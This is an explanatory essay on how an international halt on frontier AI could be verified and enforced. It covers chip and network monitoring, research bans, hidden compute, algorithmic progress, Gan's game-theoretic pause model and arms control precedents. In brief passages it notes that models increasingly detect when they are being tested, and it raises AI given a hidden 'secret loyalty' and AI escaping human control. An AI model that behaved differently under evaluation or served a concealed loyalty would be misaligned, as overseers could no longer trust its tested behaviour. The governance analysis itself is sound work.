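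Network taps are separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts would compare the sample with what the declared task should have produced. Both sides could examine the design together, and technicians could fit some versions to existing data centres. Analysts would learn nothing from the taps if the data were encrypted and the owner withheld the key. The most thorough version would record all the traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. In 2025, proving from this data that a data centre had done only the declared work was still an open problem.

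Sensors that measure power use or heat can show how hard the chips are working. If a data centre uses more power than its declared tasks need, it is probably doing something else too. But sensors do not show what the chips computed, so inspectors would also repeat random segments of a declared training run on chips they trust and check that the results roughly match. They could do this in a building where they supply and guard the computers and the developer controls what information leaves, so that little more than a verdict gets out. All of these measurements have margins of error that could hide a small amount of forbidden work. The sensors are simple, but precise accounting might require one for every chip. Researchers also still lack complete methods for interpreting the readings and detecting faked training records.

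To find undeclared data centres, which taps and sensors cannot detect, inspectors would check random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction.

The three approaches that rely on people, which are whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence, can reveal any sort of violation. Whistleblowers are promising because large AI projects involve many people. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, three leading models of 2023 and 2024, name between 287 and 1,254 contributors each, and probably leave out most of the people who built the data centres. Interviews can expose a violation even when the people interviewed do not intend to reveal it, because a group that lies has to keep its story consistent. National intelligence agencies can search for a hidden project without the other side's cooperation.

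Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work all have precedents and could start quickly, but their reliability is unknown. A violator might use a small, loyal team of good liars. Intelligence findings are also hard for other countries to check, which matters if a government wants those countries to support sanctions.

The protection six approaches give depends on how independent they are. Suppose each has a 30% chance of detecting a particular violation. If they are fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If the three that rely on people always succeed or fail together, it falls to 76%, and if the three technical ones do too, it falls to 51%. Some of the approaches are likely to fail together. AI that replaces engineers would leave fewer potential whistleblowers, interviewees and spies, although agencies could still intercept communications. The three technical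 approaches all monitor AI chips, so they would all miss a project that managed to use ordinary consumer devices.

The paper's conclusion also applies to projects larger than the smallest ones the MIRI draft bans. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s would do about 10^25 FLOP in two months, ten times the draft's cap. The draft also requires inspectors to find groups of just over 16 chips. Support for the six approaches therefore does not extend to everything in the draft, especially its restrictions on small projects.

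The technical approaches were far from ready in 2025. Scher and colleagues thought that secure monitoring features for chips would take another two to five years to develop, and their draft relies on resident inspectors until then. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems on their list were getting little or no attention. One exception was a design related to network taps, for which researchers received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, a tiny sum compared with the cost of the chips the taps would monitor.

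### Why research is harder to check than chips

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check the part of the MIRI draft that limits research. The basic difficulty is that useful experiments can be small. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the capacity of eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s is half the size at which the draft requires a group of chips to be declared, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which a training run needs approval. A team could do such work on equipment the agreement would let it keep at home.

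The rule itself is also less clear. Inspectors can measure the size of a training run, but they need judgement to decide whether a new method would, in the draft's words, "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. Researchers often cannot predict what their work will lead to. Scher leaves open where to draw the line, and any method of checking will be less reliable if the two sides disagree about what they are checking for.

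Inspectors would have some advantages. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research at the highest level. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a covert team would eventually need a lot of compute to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. If inspectors checked the code of every training run in the monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods, the team could not use its discoveries there and would also need a large hidden data centre. Criminal penalties would also deter most researchers and investors. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but he calls this speculative.

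Scher lists 28 possible measures. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be the easiest to introduce and probably the best at uncovering secret projects. They have well-tested precedents, such as an American programme for reporting financial crime that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. For organisations that admit to doing related work, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect the company's commercial secrets. The inspectors would need to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody could trick it.

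Another option is to test new models for abilities that the permitted compute and methods cannot explain. An unexpected improvement would suggest that somebody was doing forbidden research. This works only on models that inspectors can access, and models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

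Many of these measures involve watching people. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices without personal devices, and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists do not consider them reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. The measures would still affect far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon.

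Automating AI research would change the problem more than any of these measures. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor these systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face for monitoring people. But a violator could easily copy an AI system, and would no longer need to recruit scarce experts who might talk. A hidden data centre could then run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Scher considers such data centres the hardest challenge for verification.

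### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the United States and China could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips if they worked together. The estimate is part of Plan A, the group's proposal for a deal between the two countries. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the plan, outlines how the group reached the estimate. Most chips are in data centres that use the output of entire power plants, so investigators would begin there. They would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC.

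The estimate for large data centres is well supported, since Scher and colleagues also find that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of chips. Customer records are weaker evidence, because they identify the buyer but not always where a chip ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The Chinese authorities could look for those chips, but the United States would have to believe that they had reported everything they found. No country has yet carried out such a search with a rival's inspectors watching, so the 98.5% figure is a forecast.

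Enforcement depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the total. If a search found 98.5% of the chips in a country with the equivalent of two million H100s, the equivalent of 30,000 would remain. Working together, these could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours, so the search would not be enough to enforce that limit against a government determined to break it.

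It might still be enough to prevent a breakout. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country with only the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. This is compatible with the nine hours because the draft's cap is deliberately far below the level its authors expect to be dangerous. But better algorithms would shorten that time, and a covert project could use its chips to look for them.

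The violator would also have to keep the chips hidden throughout. Intelligence agencies could probably find a single site with 30,000 H100s. Dividing the chips among smaller sites would make each site harder to detect, but it would require more people to build and run them, any of whom might reveal their existence.

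## How a computing restriction weakens as technology advances

A fixed limit on computing protects people less each year, even if every party obeys it. Researchers learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a training run below the limit can produce a more dangerous model. Better chips give more compute to people whom inspectors do not monitor. Legal data centres grow, so any member that breaks the agreement has more compute to use. Meanwhile, undetected projects continue their work. Some remedies for one of these problems make another worse.

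### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. The older standard figure is threefold, based on models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running AI models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses newer models, from 2023 to 2025, and gets a higher figure of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data.

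The latest review is *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks go out of date within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one common method, used carelessly, would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million, in one year.

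Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and that the requirement falls threefold a year. After ten years it would be 10^25 ÷ 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in two days. The requirement would fall below the level at which the MIRI draft bans training after about two years, and below the level at which a run needs approval after about six. If the requirement instead fell twofold a year, then after ten years the run would still take one H100 about four months. If it fell tenfold a year, the run would take one second, which is hard to believe, so Ho's best guess may be right for the next year or two but cannot be used as a forecast for a decade.

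Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the older rate. Scher and colleagues worry that such jumps might give inspectors little warning. A steady threefold fall in compute needs would at least let inspectors see the agreement weakening.

A developer can also stay under a training limit without a new algorithm. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Another method is to use more compute when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that inspectors cannot detect this just by looking for unusually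 heavy use, because better algorithms will also reduce the compute needed to run models this way.

### Why progress might slow under a halt

All these estimates come from years when developers were using more and more compute, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs.

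If this is right, a cap on the size of training runs would also hold back much of the progress in algorithms, and small covert runs would gain less than the averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the headline result relies on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Ho adds that AI capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

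Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give another reason to expect a slowdown, which is that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. In their model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute slows both algorithmic progress and the growth in task length. However, the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is what a covert project with few chips would be hoping for.

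A halt would also remove some sources of better data. Developers often train cheaper models on text generated by stronger models, but nobody can distil a dangerous model that hasn't been built. Existing models could still supply training data.

The ban on research would slow progress further. If it cut research effort to 10% of its previous level, the top of Scher's guessed range, and progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP would take 63 years instead of six. But research often has diminishing returns. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would give almost a third of the speed, and the same fall would take about 20 years. Even a fairly successful ban might therefore protect a threshold for decades but not for a century.

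### Better chips, more chips and more time

The MIRI draft limits computing capacity rather than the number of chips, so a developer cannot get around it by buying better ones. But capacity gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the largest group of chips allowed without monitoring, equal to 16 H100s, would cost about $16,000 after ten years instead of $500,000, and far more people could afford one. A new way to make AI chips without giant factories would be an even bigger problem for inspectors. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI study, Barnett (2026) considers this unlikely to happen soon because new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature.

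The longer a covert project can wait, the fewer chips it needs. The 30,000 hidden H100s in the earlier example could do about 10^27 FLOP a year, roughly one frontier training run. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same chips would achieve about 59,000 times as much per year a decade later. The project would not have to discover those improvements itself if researchers elsewhere were still publishing them.

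A long secret project also has more chances to go wrong. It would need a secret supply of new chips as the old ones wore out, and any member of staff might reveal it. If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 12% chance for 20. But a project that needed only five years would have a 59% chance of staying hidden long enough.

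The number of hidden chips could also be much larger than 30,000. A reader discussing *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate of how much compute China could obtain covertly. A competent effort that started a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

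### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how growing compute could undermine a pause between two countries. The leader is six months ahead. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes development.

Gan first calculates how long the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. If *G* is the gap, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*. This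 formula assumes that *a* stays constant. In the full model *a* grows, and Gan chooses the inputs so that at the start of the pause the follower, which is six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up.

During the pause the gap does not change, but the follower's growing stock of chips would let it do research faster if it cheated. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's potential speed doubles every year. A follower that broke out in month 24 would therefore need only 5.74 months to catch up.

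The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time at zero in his main example. Inspectors have to find the violation within the window. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time. A country caught in time gets 1.0, the same as in a race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

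If inspectors find a violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they find it within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach 32%, *mw* must be about 0.383. If the window halves, the inspectors must double their detection rate to keep the same chance.

Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept a monitoring cost of at most 1.5. Gan sets that cost at 27*m*, where *m* is the monitoring rate, which limits *m* to about 0.056. To deter cheating, inspectors need a window of at least 0.383 ÷ *m* months. At the maximum rate this is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

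| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Most that each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The window shrinks to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries would no longer choose to cooperate. If they also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and it lasts through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

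These inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not predictions about any real treaty. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost has no empirical basis either. The general result, that the window shrinks, is more robust, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. If governments froze the supply of chips, catch-up time in this model would stop shrinking. It would also be longer than 12 months from the start, because the follower could not add chips while catching up.

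Of the inputs Gan varied one at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring had the largest effect on when cooperation ends. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting has the same effect. The result also depends heavily on how similar the two countries are. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring.

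The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The model also fixes the leader's window at 12 months. If that window shrinks as compute grows too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

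Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive to a government that weighs its payoffs as Gan assumes, but a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The second figure is more worrying because the regime is meant to prevent even one success. To reduce it to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to work at six times the rate, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

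The threat to restart the race must also be credible. In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather lose its position than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement becomes too expensive after 10.4 months. The countries that most fear a race may therefore find it hardest to deter others by threatening one.

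### Why the AI Futures Project expects its own deal to end

Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. *Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons not to expect the wider deal to last indefinitely.

The biggest risk is political breakdown. The START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and that treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander thinks that an AI deal that did nothing for 50 years would probably collapse.

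The search would also miss 1.5% of chips. The group estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is reassuring for a ten-year deal but a serious problem for a permanent one.

The last reason is that people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. Alexander argues that once a computer that a university might own is enough, two countries that distrust each other can no longer make a verifiable deal, because anyone could hide a few such machines. Governments could slow this development with little sacrifice, but he thinks stopping it entirely might require measures that seem authoritarian, or a general slowdown in economic progress.

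A stable government could renew a treaty, and a better search could reduce the number of hidden chips. But if efficient methods make dangerous AI cheap to train, nobody can make people forget those methods. Barnett considers a state's refusal to accept inspections reversible, but continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Plan A avoids this problem by treating the deal as a transitional measure, meant to deliver what the plan requires within a decade or two.

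### What the remedies would cost

Governments could keep lowering the thresholds. The MIRI draft allows the head of its technical body to lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. But if compute requirements fell threefold a year, the smallest monitored group of chips would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to turn to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and say that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

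Barnett suggests some milder steps against training runs spread over many small sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic such runs produce. A memory limit would affect few people, but traffic monitoring would affect anyone with an internet connection, and a competent violator might evade it.

Limiting research would deal with the cause, and Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits of this kind. Governments could ban certain experiments, as the MIRI draft does, and could also restrict what researchers publish. The argument for secrecy is that any covert project can use a published method for free. Google's researchers published the transformer, and competitors then built on it.

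Plan A would instead make AI research transparent. Outside scientists could then judge whether a new method is dangerous, and the American and Chinese governments could see what each other's researchers are doing. Companies might also invest less in discoveries that their competitors could read about immediately, although being first could still be profitable. If research were secret and only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, either could run it on hidden chips without the public knowing there was anything to worry about.

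The better policy depends on whose covert project is the main danger. Secrecy would do most to stop small groups and other countries, but little to stop two governments that oversee each other's laboratories and already know the secrets. It would also require a government to decide which ideas scientists may discuss, and the restriction could easily spread to neighbouring fields. Restricting papers on algorithms would not be enough if, as Ho suspects, most of the recent gains came from better data. Preparing training data is an ordinary business, and one company in it, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

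Freezing chip production would be much easier to enforce than limits on research, and it would stop the growth in compute that shrinks Gan's response window. But the world would lose all the useful work that the additional chips would have done.

A freeze would also make hidden chips more important. If a country has two million legal H100s, 30,000 hidden ones add 1.5% to its compute. If the legal stock has shrunk to 100,000, they add 30%. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes letting compute grow while holding algorithms back, since a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra compute is "dry tinder" if the deal collapses. The AI Futures Project is also interested in a version that limits compute instead, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

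### When monitoring would reach everyone

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, but suppose that a run of 10^27 FLOP is just enough today. The table shows how long it would be, at different speeds of progress, before a year of computing on 16 H100s, or on one, was also enough.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | A year on 16 H100s is enough after | A year on one H100 is enough after |
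|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 years | 5 years |
| Threefold | 7 years | 9 years |
| Twofold | 11 years | 15 years |
| Threefold progress at a tenth of its speed | 69 years | 94 years |

If the dangerous level is really 1,000 times higher, this adds about six years at the threefold rate and three at the tenfold rate. Cheaper chips would let ordinary people afford the hardware sooner. A strong research ban matters far more than the starting point, because it could extend a few years to most of a century.

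Monitoring would probably spread in stages. When 16 H100s are enough for dangerous training, inspectors would have to cover universities and small companies as well as large data centres. When one is enough, governments could still register every AI chip at the point of sale, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft. Registration would burden owners, but nobody would have to monitor their other computers. When dangerous training works on the consumer devices that people already own, a register of AI chips would be useless, and a government determined to prevent every violation would have to inspect what private computers are doing.

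A computing restriction could weaken sooner if somebody trains a dangerous model before the restriction begins. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, and the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even a government that deleted its copies could not prove to others that none remained. Barnett includes models that can do much of the work of AI research among these dangerous models, because they could find the more efficient algorithms themselves. If such a model became public, inspectors would need to monitor every group of chips able to run it, even if training methods had improved only slowly.

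## Who would control the monitoring authority, and how long it could last

Whoever controls an authority that can stop any state or company from building dangerous AI could abuse that power, for example by shutting down a rival's legal data centres or overlooking a covert project of their own. But if governments limit the authority's powers to prevent this, it may be too weak to stop a determined violator.

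### Four ways the authority could fail

Capture means that one member gains control of the authority and uses it against the others. The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft make this harder, but they give the other members little protection if the two countries act together.

Even if nobody captured the authority, somebody could use its monitoring for other ends. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission for disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and the Security Council replaced the commission later that year. AI inspectors would hold even more tempting information. A register of data centres is also a list of targets, and a company's training code is worth a lot to its competitors.

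A monitoring authority could slowly decay without anyone intending harm. Funding cuts at the State Department and at American nuclear and intelligence agencies have left the United States less able to carry out a new arms treaty, even if politics allowed one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. An AI inspectorate might decay faster, because its staff would have to keep up with covert researchers. A ban on research would also shrink the pool of experts it could recruit.

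A mistaken rule could also become nearly impossible to repeal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. An amendment would need the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and the parties have never passed one. The 1967 cutoff may be sensible, but a bad rule would be just as hard to change. An AI treaty with similar amendment rules could keep a badly chosen cap on computing in place for generations, delaying medicines or other benefits.

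Protecting the monitoring authority against one failure can make another more likely. For example, giving each major power a veto makes it harder to capture, but also lets any of them block the repeal of a mistaken rule.

### The argument against centralisation

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, makes a detailed case against centralisation, although it concerns a project that builds AI, not a body that inspects it. It considers whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It concludes that merging would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but that nobody should be confident either way.

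The argument starts with the loss of competitors. One merged project would have more resources than any of several separate ones, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because several projects would have to share the president's attention.

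This would make a coup easier. The people in charge could keep the best systems for themselves. They could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve particular people, and fewer independent experts would be able to find it.

Governments could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, requiring the project to publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such checks would last, because a government could reverse them. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to offer people useful products to survive, whatever the government's policy is.

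Competition may protect people less than this suggests. Several companies in one country answer to the same government, which could take control of them in an emergency. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and accepts that a higher risk could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone who puts it at 50% could agree with the whole argument about power and still prefer a single project, provided it would be safer.

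Only part of the argument applies to a monitoring authority. An inspectorate does not need to own the world's best AI, and under a halt everyone could keep using the models that already exist. But its checks would also be policies that governments could reverse. Forethought suggests, as one way to govern several projects, that a central body approve the training of significantly more capable AI, so its main objection is to a monopoly on building AI. Monitoring would be harder to separate from such a monopoly if inspectors came to depend on advanced AI, or if the authority ran the only data centres exempt from the rules.

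Another objection is that even a well-meaning authority, if it could overpower everyone else, would leave them free only for as long as it allowed, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. People generally treat others well partly because they need their cooperation, so an authority that needed nobody would have less reason to stay kind. It would also attract people who want power.

Rich democracies already have armies that could crush their citizens, but those armies don't rule. One reason is that a government that terrorises its workers destroys the wealth it depends on. This protection is weaker in countries that depend on oil revenue, and it could almost disappear if AI did most of the work. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. If the comparison holds, governments should establish checks on a monitoring authority before AI makes them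 less dependent on their citizens.

### The argument that some concentration is unavoidable

The opposing argument assumes that advanced AI will lead to something like Bostrom's "easy nukes", cheap weapons with no affordable defence. Deterrence has worked between a few nuclear powers, but it would not restrain thousands of groups. Governments could try to control the materials instead. For a biological weapon, this might mean inspecting every laboratory in the world, which could be more intrusive than restricting AI. Releasing powerful models first to see what happens would not be safe either, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

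On this view, somebody has to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading and must be strong enough to succeed. Sharing out the AI itself would be a mistake. It would be better to have a few systems and give many people a say in what they do, for instance by having a legislature set their goals.

If attack really is that easy, the case for some concentration of power is strong, but no single party has to be stronger than all the others. A coalition can stop a newcomer if it is stronger than the newcomer, even if none of its members can dominate the rest. Such a coalition can still oppress outsiders, but its members could restrain one another.

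Political control over a few systems is also hard to guarantee. A legislature can vote on what an AI system should do, but whoever operates it might ignore the vote. In an ordinary state, the president needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. If AI did their jobs, the legislature would need a direct way to stop the system.

Some people who favour concentrating power are relaxed about its worst outcome, dictatorship. They argue that in a very rich future, even a dictator with only a little goodwill could give everyone an excellent life at almost no cost. Most dictators might have that much goodwill, but nobody could do anything about one who didn't.

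### How long arms control agreements have lasted

Arms control offers the closest precedents for a worldwide restriction on AI. The table shows how five attempts had fared by December 2026.

| Agreement | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Never took effect | Soviet objections to an American head start and the loss of the veto |
| NPT (in force 1970) | 56 years so far | Secret programmes, North Korea's departure, three failed review conferences |
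| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | 51 years so far | No inspections, and a huge Soviet programme that violated it from the start |
| New START (in force 2011) | 15 years, with inspections for nine | The pandemic, the war in Ukraine, then expiry |
| Iran nuclear deal (in effect 2016) | Two years with all its members, almost ten in name | American withdrawal, then the return of UN sanctions |

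The Baruch Plan came closest to centralised monitoring. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented it to the UN in June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

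The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, because the Baruch Plan would otherwise have required it to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States kept a monopoly. It also expected the United States to command a majority in any vote. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have rejected any plan, but the same dispute could arise today if the leader in AI asked others to stop before it accepted the same limits.

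The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required less, and most countries joined it. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the others promised not to build any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies.

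The inspections have had serious gaps. Inspectors used to visit mainly the sites that governments had declared, and they discovered Iraq's large secret programme only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then obtained wider powers, but only in countries that agreed to them. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the NPT's members failed for the third time in a row to agree on the outcome of a review conference. Disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran caused the three failures. The treaty remains in force because it does not depend on those conferences.

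The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then violated it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

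The Soviet programme ran for 14 years, from 1975 until a defector exposed it in 1989, which is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers to find a covert AI project. A programme with a 10% chance of exposure each year would have only a 23% chance of lasting that long. The Soviet programme may have been lucky, but more likely a police state can keep the yearly risk well below 10%.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American officials found no large-scale violation afterwards, although they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Limits can therefore outlast inspections for a while, at least when a small violation would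 bring little advantage. This is less reassuring for AI, where a successful breakout from the limits might be decisive.

The end of the treaty also left both countries free to put stored warheads back on their missiles. They had met the limits partly by removing and storing these warheads, and their deployed arsenals could nearly double if they put back as many as possible. They could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. In November 2026 the United States, Russia and China agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

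The United States was the first country to leave the Iran nuclear deal, although Iran was the one under inspection. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme and exceptionally thorough inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then expanded its programme, according to AFP's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* (2025). The UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, three weeks before the deal's planned end. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025), the deal had opponents in both countries from the beginning. American critics thought its limits expired too soon, while Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had wanted a shorter term.

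Iran's case is a warning that enforcement by force can leave inspectors without access. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But inspectors had not been back to the bombed sites by November 2026, and nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). A strike on a data centre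 under the MIRI draft's "Protective Actions" could similarly destroy the chips that inspectors know about and leave them without the access they need to find the rest.

### What the record implies about centuries

The nuclear record is far too short to show that any arrangement could last for centuries. If the NPT had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have had a 57% chance of lasting its first 56 years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 0.1%, it would have had a 95% chance. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, although the two rates imply very different odds of lasting a century. Ruling out a yearly rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a collapse.

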